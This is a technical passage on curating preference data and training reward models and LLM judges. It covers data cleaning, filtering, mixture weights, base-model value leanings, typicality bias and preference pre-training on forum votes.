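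Curation began with 80,000 pairs and took eight rounds to build a set of under a million. A language model first described each pair by task type, how objective and how controversial the choice was, and which qualities the user probably wanted, and it wrote a short guideline for judging that prompt. Human annotators then checked a subset. They had to use a search engine for factual claims and have a language model run any code, but they made the final decision. Human-checked labels are called gold, and labels from language models are called silver.

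Each round went as follows:

1. The researchers trained a reward model on the silver pairs and tested it on the gold ones.
2. For each gold pair that the model got wrong or was unsure about, they looked for similar pairs among those not yet checked. If the model gave the human choice a probability of 50% or less, they retrieved eight. At 60% they retrieved four, and at 90% just one.
3. Several language models labelled the new pairs, with similar gold pairs in their instructions as examples. The researchers combined their verdicts and added the results to the silver set.

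No one reviewed the remaining tens of millions of pairs by hand. The researchers trained another reward model on gold pairs only. They kept a pair if its original label agreed with this gold model and with either the language models or the best reward model from the eight rounds. They also tried swapping "chosen" and "rejected" in the discarded pairs and adding the swapped pairs back to the data.

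This took fewer than 20 annotators about nine months. At the reported rate of 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week, they made roughly 100,000 in total, equal to about 0.4% of the number of pairs in the final set.

### What cleaning gained

To separate the effects of cleaning and size, Liu, Zeng and colleagues trained reward models on the growing pool with and without each cleaning step. The table gives average test scores.

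| Pairs used | Starting data | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, original labels | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtered by models, no human guidance | 71.0 | 74.2 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| Filtered with human guidance, discarded pairs swapped and added | 73.0 | 83.0 |

Over eight rounds, adding preference pairs with their original labels raised the score by 2.2 points. Cleaning the same pool with human guidance raised it by 8 points, even though it left fewer pairs to train on. In the next stage, adding another 12 million uncleaned pairs did not improve on the starting model. Training on 290,000 cleaned pairs was enough for a model with 8 billion parameters to beat the best earlier public reward model, which had 70 billion.

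Reversing the labels of the discarded pairs added 4 points when human judgments had guided the filter, but only 0.3 when they hadn't. Reversing correct labels would have damaged the training data, so the 4-point gain suggests that many of the labels the guided filter discarded were the wrong way round, at least by the standards of these tests.

The annotators' own contribution is less clear. In a separate experiment, the same people labelled three comparable sets of pairs with different amounts of help. When they saw only the conversation and the two answers, their labels improved the starting model by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when they also had the descriptions and guidelines written by a language model, and 3.2 when they could use search engines and language models as well. But the three sets already differed by up to 0.6 points in how well they trained a reward model, so unaided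 judgment may have added nothing. The improvement came from careful checking, much of it done with the help of models.

The finished reward model also performs about as well as the language models that labelled its data. All of those models combined into a single judge averaged 86.0 on the seven tests, compared with 85.7 for the 8-billion-parameter reward model. Much of the reward model's ability could therefore come from the labelling models' general training, through their labels, and the human judgments could have served mainly to steer those models.

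The improvement over earlier reward models came from the base model as well as the labels. The model that scored 85.7 was built on Llama 3.1. A reward model of the same size, built on Qwen3 and trained on the same 26 million pairs, averaged 79.3. The best earlier public model averaged 73.8, so more than half of the 12-point improvement depended on the choice of base model.

Cleaning also narrows what a reward model can learn from the data. Annotators worked first on objective and uncontroversial pairs, and discarded any pair they couldn't decide. They followed a guideline for each pair instead of their own taste, which Liu, Zeng and colleagues acknowledge may lose minority preferences. A developer who wants to know where people disagree should keep the undecided pairs in a separate set rather than delete them.

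A team can scale the method to its budget. Liu, Zeng and colleagues suggest assuming 50 cents for a human-checked (gold) pair, 5 cents for a (silver) pair that language models label using human examples, and 1 cent for a pair that passes the automatic filter. At those prices, $50,000 would pay for 50,000 gold pairs, 300,000 silver pairs and a million filtered pairs. The gold pairs would use half the money and make up less than 4% of the data.

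### Filtering by agreement with a reward model

A cheaper approach is to use an existing reward model to check the labels. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) did this for five DPO datasets: TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer and Code-Preference-Pairs. For each pair, they checked whether FsfairX, a public reward model, scored the chosen answer higher than the rejected one. It did so for only 70–80% of pairs in four of the datasets. Agreement was higher for the code dataset, where missing features and syntax errors make the worse answer easier to spot.

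This doesn't mean that 20–30% of the labels are wrong, because the reward model makes mistakes as well. In Liu, Zeng and colleagues' tests, FsfairX was right on 84.7% of *RewardBench* and agreed with 63.1% of Arena votes. Suppose that both the labels and the reward model are right 85% of the time, and that their errors are unrelated. They will agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$0.85 \times 0.85 + 0.15 \times 0.15 = 0.745$$

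That is in the middle of the observed range. Under these assumptions, the reward model is wrong in half of its disagreements with the labels, so a filter that deletes those cases removes as many correct labels as wrong ones. The filter still raises the share of correct labels from 85% to 97%, but it removes a quarter of the data, probably the more difficult quarter.

The filter can't remove errors that the labels and the reward model share. FsfairX was trained on eight public sources, which probably included some of the data it was checking. If GPT-4 overrated long answers in UltraFeedback, for instance, and FsfairX learned the same bias, the filter would keep the affected pairs and could make the bias stronger. Djuhera and colleagues got broadly similar results with a second reward model, but this is reassuring only if that model was trained on different data.

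The researchers then built UltraMix, a mixture drawn from all five datasets. A language model rated each prompt for quality and difficulty. They kept pairs if the prompt was good and not very easy, and if FsfairX preferred the chosen answer. Next, they dropped pairs whose chosen answers had low scores, using a much stricter limit for the code dataset so that it wouldn't dominate, and removed duplicates. This left 170,000 pairs.

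Policies trained on this version did slightly better overall than those trained on TuluDPO, the best of the original datasets, but worse at coding and at following precise instructions. The filter had changed the balance of topics. For example, information-seeking prompts made up a much smaller share than in TuluDPO. So the researchers added 17,000 maths and coding pairs. They then added 3,000 pairs on information and reasoning, for which they accepted prompts of average quality. The table shows average scores over 14 tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding and other skills.

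| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 50.1 | 56.6 |
| TuluDPO | 54.0 | 59.6 |
| UltraMix, 170,000 pairs | 54.2 | 60.5 |
| UltraMix, 187,000 pairs | 55.4 | 61.6 |
| UltraMix, 190,000 pairs | 56.0 | 62.1 |

The final version is 30% smaller than TuluDPO and gave better results on six other language models. But Djuhera and colleagues chose the additions after seeing scores on the same tests they used to report the improvement, so some of the gain may not carry over to other tasks. The study also measures how well policies perform, and a mixture that teaches a policy to solve maths problems isn't necessarily best for teaching an evaluator to judge answers.

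Every filter changes the mixture weights, because a rule that applies equally to every pair can still remove half of one source and a tenth of another. Developers should recalculate the share of each source and prompt type after every filtering step.

### Keeping the hard pairs instead

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) recommend almost the opposite filter in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*. They use a policy already trained on preferences to compute the score that DPO implies for each answer, then keep the 10% of pairs in which the chosen answer's lead over the rejected answer is smallest.

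They argue that easy pairs use up training time and teach the model little. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, each pair pushes on the gap between its two scores with a strength of 1 minus the probability that the model gives to the label. That strength is about 0.05 when the model already scores the preferred response 3 points higher, compared with 0.5 when the scores are equal.

But the push keeps growing as the model scores the rejected response further above the chosen one, reaching 0.95 at a lead of −3. Qi and colleagues rank pairs by the signed lead rather than its absolute size, so the pairs where the model's scores most strongly contradict the label come first. If their scoring model contradicted a fifth of the labels, as FsfairX did, the selected 10% would consist entirely of pairs that Djuhera and colleagues would have discarded.

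Even so, Qi and colleagues report that training on their selected data beat training on the full dataset in about two thirds of comparisons. These covered both reward models and DPO, using SHP, UltraFeedback, RLHFlow and an earlier Skywork dataset. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that most disagreements are labelling errors. Perhaps many of the disputed labels are correct, but belong to difficult pairs that the scoring models get wrong. The two studies also used different scoring models, datasets and tests, so neither result refutes the other.

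When a reward model disagrees with a pair's label, the Skywork method checks the pair again before keeping it, swapping its labels or discarding it. A developer without the budget for that could read 100 of the pairs in which the reward model scores the rejected response furthest above the chosen one. Deleting such pairs makes sense if most of the labels look wrong, but would remove some of the most useful data if most look right.

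### A small mixture with constructed pairs

In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained the reward model for NVIDIA's models of the same name on 82,000 pairs from three sources. About 10,000 came from HelpSteer2 and 36,000 from HelpSteer3, after the researchers removed 4,000 pairs that annotators had rated as equal. The researchers constructed the other 36,000 or so themselves.

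The constructed pairs reverse the usual practice of taking the better answer from the stronger model. The researchers had a language model rewrite each prompt to be slightly off topic. A stronger model answered the altered prompt, which gave a fluent answer to the wrong question. A weaker model answered the original, and its answer became the chosen one. As with the off-topic pairs that Rosset and colleagues added to forum votes, a reward model has to check whether the answer fits the prompt. The researchers also tried prompting strong models for answers with subtle errors, but that didn't work.

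With a 72-billion-parameter base model, the recipe scored 95.2% on *RewardBench*. The Skywork reward model, trained on 26 million pairs, scored 96.4% with 8 billion parameters. These scores don't show whether a small mixture is enough, because one base model is nine times the size of the other and the test is nearly saturated. An earlier NVIDIA reward model with 70 billion parameters scored 93.9% on *RewardBench* but averaged only 71.6% across the seven tests that Liu, Zeng and colleagues used. Wang, Lee and colleagues themselves found that reward models with low *RewardBench* scores usually produced poor policies, but the highest-scoring model didn't always produce the best one.

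Like Malik and colleagues, they found that when they trained the policy on prompts unlike those in the preference data, the reward model gave misleading scores and training sometimes collapsed. They therefore trained the policy on a subset of the reward model's own prompts. They also left out maths and competitive programming, which automatic checks can score more reliably. In early experiments, including maths prompts at this stage had lowered the policy's score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, by two points. A small mixture is easier to label well, but it limits where developers can safely use the resulting reward model.

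### Setting the weights

After cleaning the data, the developer must decide how much of each source to use. The default is to train on every pair once, which weights each source by its size. Since size mostly reflects how cheap the labels were, this favours AI-labelled data and votes.

A simple alternative is to cap the number of pairs from each source. A cap of 100,000 shrinks the RLHFlow mixture to 479,043 pairs, lowers UltraFeedback's share from 43% to 21%, and raises the share labelled by people from 34% to 54%. The developer can also multiply the loss on each pair by a weight for its source, which keeps all the data but makes some of it count for less. Repeating a small source during training has a similar effect, but with a greater risk that the model memorises those pairs.

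A developer could choose weights by training a reward model on every plausible mixture and comparing the results, but four possible weights for each of eight sources already give 65,536 mixtures. In *Foundational Autoraters* (2024), Vu and colleagues describe a shortcut they used for FLAMe, a Google evaluator trained on more than five million human judgments from over 100 tasks. They took a partly trained model, trained it briefly on one task at a time, and gave more weight to the tasks that raised its *RewardBench* scores. The resulting evaluator reached competitive scores on *RewardBench* with about 25 times fewer training examples.

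For eight sources, this takes eight short training runs. But each run measures the effect of adding a little more of one source to a particular model, and that effect may shrink or reverse as the source's weight grows. Two sources that teach the same thing will both look useful, even though the second adds little once the first is in the mixture. The choice of test also matters. Given Frick and colleagues' results for the original *RewardBench*, weights tuned for that test could make a chatbot less popular.

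More recent methods mostly adjust a mixture pair by pair instead of source by source. The Skywork loop adds pairs that resemble the reward model's mistakes, and UltraMix adds pairs on topics where the policy was weak. Both change how much each source contributes, but neither produces weights that another developer could copy. The right amounts depend on what the base model has already learned, which pairs remain after cleaning and what the evaluator is for.

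Choosing the weights therefore still involves a good deal of guesswork. A developer can reduce it by varying one source at a time, for example by training with Arena at 0, 10, 20, 40 and 100% of the mixture while keeping the base model and the total number of pairs fixed. They should measure both overall accuracy and the preferences on which the sources conflict, using prompts from neither source. If the reward model averages the sources, its preference on refusals should change gradually and cross zero near the calculated point. If it has learned to tell them apart, the preference may barely move between 10 and 40%, or may depend on how each test prompt is worded. Retraining on one of the mixtures with different random seeds shows how much the results vary by chance, and any weights whose results fall within that range are equally defensible.

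## What general language training contributes, and what preference training changes

Reward models trained on the same preference data, weighted the same way, can still rank answers differently if they started from different base models. The 26 million Skywork pairs, for example, produced a much more accurate reward model on Llama 3.1 than on Qwen3. A base model's leanings towards particular words, values and kinds of answer can also carry over into the reward model, and preference training is unlikely to change them unless the pairs relate to them.

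### Frequency and choice

Next-token training moves the probability a model gives an answer closer to how often people write such an answer in that context. Preference training depends only on which answer people chose, not on how common the answer is.

Suppose somebody asks on a baking forum why their dough hasn't risen, and that in general text, 60% of replies to such questions amount to "give it more time", while 5% say that the yeast may be dead and explain how to test it. A well-trained base model makes the waiting reply 12 times as probable as the yeast reply, a difference of 2.48 in log-probability. But suppose that when people see both replies, 80% choose the one about yeast. A reward model fitted to those choices under the Bradley-Terry model should score the yeast reply 1.39 higher.

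RLHF combines the two. The best possible policy under the penalty that Rafailov and colleagues analysed is

$$\pi(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The reference model makes the waiting reply 12 times as likely as the yeast reply. If β is 1, the reward multiplies the odds of the yeast reply by 4, so the waiting reply is still 3 times as likely under the policy. If β is 0.5, the reward multiplies those odds by 16, and the yeast reply becomes the more likely one, by 4 to 3. The policy therefore still reflects the frequencies in ordinary text, and a moderate preference may not reverse the ranking they produce.

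A reward model's formula has no term for the base model's probabilities. Any influence the base model has comes through the network's hidden states, so a developer has to measure it by experiment.

The labels also contain very little information compared with general text. A label with two possible values carries at most one bit, so the labels on 77,000 pairs would fit into 10 kilobytes. The answers are much longer, but the preference loss uses their text only to train the model to tell the chosen answer from the rejected one. Preference training can therefore change how the model uses distinctions it already makes, but it can't teach the model much about the world.

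### What length does to each measure

The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Each is negative, so the total falls with every extra token. A 10-token answer whose tokens each have a probability of 0.5 totals −6.9. A 40-token answer totals −14.3 even if its tokens are more predictable, at 0.7 each. Ranking answers by total log-probability therefore nearly always favors the shorter one. Dividing each total by the number of tokens gives −0.69 and −0.36, so the longer answer ranks higher.

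Extra tokens don't automatically lower a reward model's score, which often rises with length because the chosen answers in the model's training data tended to be longer. DPO's implied score falls somewhere between a reward model's score and a plain log-probability. It subtracts the reference model's log-probability from the policy's, which cancels most of the automatic penalty for length.

Averaging log-probability per token can make short texts look unusually unpredictable, because the opening words of any text are hard to predict and a short text has few later tokens to dilute them. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) found this problem in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* when they measured how predictable some short stories were. One model's story was the single word "Silence", which scored 6.2 nats per token (a nat is the unit for natural logarithms), three times the usual figure. They fixed the problem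 by placing the writing prompt before the story and averaging over the story's tokens only. Without this step, a comparison between log-probability and reward can reflect differences in length instead.

### One-word answers from ten reward models

If every answer is a single token, all answers have the same length, and a researcher can test every possible one. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* with ten public reward models, four built on Google's Gemma 2 and six on Meta's Llama 3 family. They asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as a reply, about 256,000 tokens for Gemma and 128,000 for Llama.

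They also ranked the tokens by the probabilities that chat models gave them, which put common openings such as "The" and "A" near the top because so many replies begin that way. The reward models, which scored each token as a complete answer, gave high scores to words like "love" and "wonder".

Two of the reward models came from the same developer. The one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "love", and the one built on Llama to variants of "freedom". The Gemma model's lowest scores went mostly to slurs and words for violence, while many of the Llama model's went to fragments of computer code. Christian, Kirk and colleagues took these as signs that the Gemma model had been trained for harmlessness and the Llama model for helpfulness. But according to a follow-up by Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, the developer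 used the same preference data for both, so the data alone can't explain the contrast.

To estimate how much the base model mattered across all ten reward models, the 2025 study measured how similarly each pair ranked the tokens. Whether a pair shared a base model explained 27% of the variance in this similarity. The figure describes similarity between models, not the share of any score that comes from the base model.

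The base model's influence is also hard to isolate. When Christian, Kirk and colleagues added the models' *RewardBench* leaderboard positions to the regression, position explained most of the agreement, with a coefficient of 0.69 against 0.05 for the base model. However, the top three of the ten models were all large Gemma models, and the next six were all Llama models. Leaderboard position and base model overlap too much in this sample of ten to determine how much each contributes.

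### Agency and communion

Christian, Thompson and colleagues tested the contrast between "freedom" and "love" using psychologists' distinction between agency, which concerns a person's own goals and abilities, and communion, which concerns relationships with others. A published dictionary lists words for each, such as "success" and "skills" for agency and "friends" and "family" for communion. They had the same ten reward models score 263 of these words as answers to 54 prompts. Half the prompts asked for the best or greatest thing and half for the worst.

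On the positive prompts, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, while Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed on the negative prompts. The reversal matters because a model that simply gave high scores to familiar words would rank them highly on both kinds of prompt.

Both the Gemma and Llama models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, but the gap was larger for Gemma. The Gemma models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

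Results from a second dictionary, of moral terms, were less clear. Gemma models ranked words about care higher than Llama models did as answers to "the greatest thing" and lower as answers to "the worst thing", which is consistent with a difference in values. But Gemma models ranked words about loyalty and sanctity higher for both kinds of prompt, and Llama models ranked words about authority higher for both. A difference that appears for both prompts may have more to do with the words themselves than with what they stand for.

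### Tracing the difference to the base models

The ten reward models came from several developers and had different training data, so comparing them doesn't by itself show where their leanings came from. Christian, Thompson and colleagues therefore tested the underlying language models. They measured how probable Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B made each of 82 nouns from the agency and communion dictionary as an answer to the same prompts. Llama ranked the agency words higher and Gemma ranked the communion words higher, and this pattern reversed on negative prompts.

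They found this in both the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of the two models. The pretrained versions are better evidence because Google and Meta used preference data to turn their models into chatbots, and a leaning in the instruction-tuned versions could have come from the companies' own annotators. The same leaning in the pretrained versions must have come from general text, or at least from whatever the companies included in pretraining.

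A further test used the relationship behind DPO, in which the difference between two models' log-probabilities acts as a reward. If Llama is treated as a version of Gemma that somebody has trained further, one can work out which reward would have turned Gemma into Llama, and then look for the tokens it favours most. The raw difference in log-probability doesn't work well for this. A junk token with a probability of one in a billion under Gemma and one in a million under Llama gets a difference of 6.9, although neither model would ever produce it. The researchers therefore multiplied the difference by the token's average probability under the two models:

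$$s = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\ln q - \ln p)$$

Here p is Gemma's probability for the token and q is Llama's. The junk token now scores almost zero, while a token with a probability of 5% under Gemma and 40% under Llama scores 0.47. As a check, the researchers trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "duty" and "obedience". When they compared the copy with the original, all ten words ranked at the top.

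In a comparison of Gemma with Llama on "the greatest thing ever", "Freedom" ranked first out of about 85,500 shared tokens, and "Love" ranked second from last, ahead of only the asterisks that mark bold type. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma chat models, from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap generally grew with model size. So the contrast isn't limited to small models. Its cause remains unknown, and nobody has traced it to particular documents in either company's training text.

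### How far more preference data closes the gap

Christian, Thompson and colleagues then trained their own reward models from the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, using the same settings and preference pairs for both in each experiment. The pairs were either the 77,000 in Skywork v0.2 or subsets of a larger collection, Unified Feedback. They tested the models after every 1,000 training steps.

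With the Skywork data, the gap between the two models narrowed over the first 4,000 steps as they moved towards each other, then stayed about the same until training ended at step 9,578. Gemma's scores rose for agency words like "choice" and fell for communion words like "neighbors", while Llama's rose for "families" and "compromises" and fell for "accuracy".

The choice of dataset made little difference, but the number of pairs mattered. With subsets of 13,000 to 106,000 pairs, more data brought the two models closer together, and removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 pairs. A reward model built on Qwen2.5 3B, however, leaned even further towards communion than Gemma and still differed from the other two at the largest data size.

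Another team trained two public reward models, one built on Gemma and the other on Llama, on more than 630,000 pairs, and these also showed a large gap. That team had added a term to the training loss that preserves the network's ability to generate text, which may also preserve its leanings. The main experiment used LoRA, which could have had a milder effect of the same kind because it leaves the original network fixed and trains a small set of added weights. Nobody has checked whether the gap would close sooner if the whole network could change.

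The experiments also don't show how many of the pairs involved agency or communion. Only pairs whose answers differ on these values could correct the leaning directly, and most preference pairs concern things like coding problems and factual questions. The leaning may therefore have persisted because few pairs differed on these values, and the larger subsets may have helped because they contained more pairs that did. A few thousand pairs written to differ on agency or communion might reduce the leaning more than 100,000 ordinary ones.

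One-word answers to a strange question also differ greatly from normal use. Christian, Kirk and colleagues searched for high-scoring answers of several words and found similar themes, but neither study shows how much the leaning affects the choice between two full-length replies, such as advice on a career change. A developer who cares about this should test it on full-length replies. One practical way is to train two base models on each of two datasets. If the same difference between the base models appears with both datasets, it can't come from the labels.

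### Following two models through training

Reward models get a new output layer, which makes it hard to compare them with the models they came from. A judge gives its verdict in ordinary tokens, so researchers can ask it the same question at every stage of its training. Nik Khah and Bahreini did this with OLMo-2 and Zephyr (built on Mistral 7B), two families of 7-billion-parameter models whose developers had released the intermediate versions. Both families went through instruction tuning and then DPO, and OLMo-2 also had a final round of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

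The researchers wanted to know whether training that makes a model write more predictably also makes it reward predictable writing when it acts as a judge. Each model version wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts. The researchers measured each story's predictability by its average surprise (negative log-probability per token) under the other family's base model.

Each version also judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family. The prompt ended just before the name of the winner, and the researchers compared the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the next token. This method works even with a base model that can't follow instructions. They showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results. They then estimated how much the probability of picking a story changed with its surprise, holding length fixed.

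Before relying on any verdicts, they checked whether the judges could tell a story from the same words in random order. They asked the judges once which response was "better" and once which was "more creative". In the table, a negative slope means the judge favoured the more predictable story.

| Version | Change in surprise of its own stories | Slope when asked for the better story | Chose the intact story as "better" | Chose the intact story as "more creative" |
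|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 base | – | −0.057 | 100% | 95% |
| OLMo-2 after instruction tuning | −9.2% | −0.048 | 97% | 47% |
| OLMo-2 after DPO | −7.0% | −0.064 | 98% | 47% |
| OLMo-2 final | −7.7% | −0.069 | 98% | 48% |
| Zephyr base | – | +0.024 | 97% | 88% |
| Zephyr after instruction tuning | −24.9% | +0.023 | 88% | 13% |
| Zephyr after DPO | −24.0% | +0.076 | 98% | 40% |

The stories became more predictable, but nearly all of the change came during instruction tuning, before either model was trained on preference pairs. DPO had a subtler effect, which appeared when each family's fully trained model scored the stories. Relative to the family's base model, it predicted stories from the DPO stage better than those from the instruction-tuned stage. Part of this difference is automatic, because any model predicts its own writing well. But in OLMo-2, the scoring model came from neither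 of these stages, and the same difference still appeared for all ten prompts.

### What changed in the judges

The judges' preference for predictable stories barely changed between the base and final models. The average pair of stories read by OLMo-2's judges differed in predictability by 0.40 nats per token. For such a pair, the base model was about 2.3 percentage points more likely to pick the more predictable story than if predictability had made no difference, and the final model was about 2.8 points more likely. Zephyr's preference changed in the opposite direction. These estimates are rough because they come from only ten prompts, and Nik Khah and Bahreini calculate that the preference could have grown by as much as 2.7 points on an average pair, or about 5 on the most different ones.

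Training made the judges more sensitive to the order of the stories. When the OLMo-2 base model was asked which of two stories was more creative, swapping their order changed its probability for a given story by 15 percentage points on average. For the final model, the average change was 37 points. For Zephyr, it rose from 15 to 21 points, after a dip at instruction tuning.

Length also influenced the judges more after training, but not always in the same direction. On the "creative" question, both families' judges increasingly favoured longer stories. On the "better" question, Zephyr's judges moved further towards long stories and OLMo-2's moved further towards short ones. A developer can't assume that a trained judge favours length just because most do.

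The largest change appeared when the researchers asked for the "more creative" story. Both base models nearly always chose the intact story over the scrambled one, but every later version failed the check. Most of them tended to answer "A" regardless of what they read. Zephyr's instruction-tuned version instead picked the scrambled words 87% of the time, perhaps because "creative" had come to mean "unusual". Asking for the "better" story restored good performance. This failure, too, appeared with instruction tuning, so it should not be attributed to the preference labels. A judge can pass a check under one wording of a question and fail it under another, which is a reason to run the check on the exact prompt that will be used.

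Language models supplied the preference labels in both families. Zephyr's developers used UltraFeedback, which has ratings from GPT-4, and OLMo-2's developers had GPT-4o judge the answers. The study therefore provides little evidence about how training on a large number of human choices would change a judge's taste. Both models are also small and old by current standards, and the study covered only very short fiction.

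The design also makes it hard to separate predictability from training stage. Every pair compared stories from two different training stages, and the later stories were more predictable, so a judge that favoured later-stage writing for some other reason would have seemed to favour predictability. The researchers tried to avoid this by building pairs from a single version of Zephyr. Sampling at a higher temperature, which makes improbable words more common, produced less predictable stories, but some no longer made sense. In one, a river on a map turned out not to have existed for centuries. A judge that marks such a story down may be responding to the contradiction rather than to its unpredictability.

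### A taste for familiar text

So far, general training and preference training have looked like separate influences. They overlap if people tend to choose the answer that a base model would also find more probable. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that they do, and call this tendency typicality bias. The idea comes from psychology, where experiments have found that people like things more after repeated exposure and find easily read statements more believable. In the argument, the reward that explains people's choices has two parts:

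$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

The first part is the answer's real usefulness. The second is its log-probability under a base model, and α measures how much this familiarity counts.

To estimate α, Zhang, Yu and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer in which human annotators had rated both answers equally correct. The answer with the higher average log-probability per token had the higher helpfulness rating more often than not. They estimated α at 0.57 with one large base model, Llama 3.1 405B, and 0.65 with another, GLM 4.5. An answer that is one standard deviation more typical than an equally correct rival has about a 59% chance of getting the higher rating.

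An α of 0.57 corresponds to about 14 percentage points of probability per nat when two answers are otherwise even, compared with 7 points per nat for OLMo-2's final judge. By this rough comparison, the annotators' preference for typical text was about twice as strong as the judge's, although the annotators were rating chatbot answers and the judge was reading stories.

The estimate may reflect more than a preference for familiar text. Two answers with the same correctness rating can still differ in clarity or relevance, and a clear, relevant answer is also easier to predict. The regression also doesn't control for length, which can affect both the average log-probability and the rating. The result shows that typical answers did better at equal correctness, but not that typicality was the reason.

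As a wider check, the researchers compared the probabilities that five base models assigned to the chosen and rejected answers in 2,500 pairs from each of four datasets. The chosen answer was more probable in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs. The lowest figures came from human choices between summaries, where one model's result was within the margin of error (about two points) of 50%. The pattern also appears in UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4. This comparison doesn't hold correctness fixed, but it gives a useful baseline, because an evaluator that agrees with 62% of a dataset's labels may have learned very little from them.

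### From a small bias to narrow output

Zhang, Yu and colleagues consider typicality bias an important cause of mode collapse, in which a trained chatbot gives nearly the same answer every time. Putting their two-part reward into the formula for the best policy gives

$$\pi(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{\,r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}$$

If several answers are equally useful, the last factor is the same for all of them, and the policy raises the base model's probabilities to a power above 1. This makes answers that were already common more likely and the rest less likely. For example, if three equally good jokes have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, an α of 0.57 and a β of 0.1 give a power of 6.7, and the probability of the most common joke rises to 97%.

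That calculation overstates the effect because it mixes two measures. The formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, while the researchers estimated α from the average per token. If each joke is 20 tokens long, the weight on the total log-probability is 0.57 divided by 20, and the power is only 1.29. The most common joke then rises from 50% to 55%. The effect is weaker for longer answers. It still favors the most common joke, but this estimate of α is too small to explain a chatbot that tells one joke over and over.

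Other training stages and methods probably contribute to the loss of diversity. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* found that stories became more predictable at instruction tuning, and it cites work by Karouzos and colleagues that also traces much of the loss to that stage. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study with the opposite result, in which instruction tuning preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning can make output more or less varied, depending on the model and the data, which may explain some of the disagreement.

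The narrowing doesn't erase what the base model learned. When Zhang, Yu and colleagues asked chatbots for five responses with a probability for each, instead of a single response, creative writing became 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse, and more capable models gained more. Nik Khah and Bahreini made a similar request to Zephyr, asking for a story with a probability below 10%, but the stories were as predictable as before.

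Typicality bias, annotators' preference for familiar text, makes it harder to tell where an evaluator's judgments come from. Christian, Kirk and colleagues found that their reward models generally gave higher scores to more frequent English words. This held for all ten models when the question asked for the best thing, and for seven when it asked for the worst. After they accounted for positive words being more common, it held for two models on the best-thing question and eight on the worst-thing question. They suggest that the base models' word frequencies had carried over into the scores. But annotators who favour familiar text would teach a reward model the same preference through their labels.

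A developer can separate these explanations to some extent by running the same regression twice. The first run predicts the human labels from familiarity, measured as the difference in the two responses' average log-probability under the base model, along with length and any available quality ratings. The second run replaces the labels with the trained reward model's predicted probabilities for the same pairs, which must be held out of its training. Probabilities work better here than the model's picks, because a pick treats a 60% preference as a certainty. If familiarity has the same weight in both runs, the reward model has only reproduced the annotators' taste. Any extra weight in the second run points to the base model or the training method, and collecting more labels from the same people may not remove it.

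## Training heavily on votes before the final preference data

Carefully annotated pairs are expensive, but forum votes are available by the million. In preference pre-training, a developer first trains the reward model on a very large set of votes, then on a much smaller dataset of the preferences the evaluator is supposed to learn. The extra stage clearly helps when the final dataset is small, but when it is large, the published gains for the biggest model average close to zero.

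### The original experiments

Askell and colleagues introduced this stage at Anthropic in 2021. They took pairs of texts from Stack Exchange and Reddit and counted the one with more upvotes as better. They also used Wikipedia edits that reverted suspected vandalism, counting the restored text as better. Reddit supplied 1.1 million pairs and Wikipedia 1.4 million, while Stack Exchange made up about 70% of the combined set. They trained models on this set, then on one of several smaller datasets covering summaries of articles, commonsense inference and ethical questions.

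The extra stage improved accuracy on most of these tasks, even though they have little in common with forum posts. It helped most when the final dataset had only 500 pairs, though at that size only models above roughly a billion parameters improved. It helped less with 5,000 pairs.

The models predate ChatGPT, and none of the final datasets consisted of chatbot conversations, so these results are now mostly of historical interest. But three of the technical findings still matter, partly because later work hasn't followed them up.

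An ordinary pair trains the model to score text A above text B. For the early training, Askell and colleagues replaced each ordinary pair with two others. One trains the model to score A higher with the word "GOOD" in front than with "BAD", and the other trains it to score B higher with "BAD" in front than with "GOOD". Models that started on these relabelled pairs were on average 5 points more accurate after final training on 500 pairs, and 2 points more accurate after final training on 5,000. The researchers call the ordinary pairs "ranked" and the relabelled ones "binary", but both formats compare two texts at a time.

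They suggest that ordinary pairs teach the model a detailed ranking, which it has to unlearn if the final dataset ranks things differently, while the relabelled pairs only teach it to sort texts into good and bad. To test this, they put 676 made-up symbols in a random order and trained models on versions of that order with 10, 40, 160 or 640 random swaps. They then trained each model on the original order. The more swaps in the first version, the more data the model needed in the second stage, and beyond a certain point it did worse than a model with no earlier training. Training first on a two-way split of the symbols worked about as well as training first on a moderately scrambled order. Training on votes first can therefore make a model worse if the voters' ranking is far enough from the one the developer wants.

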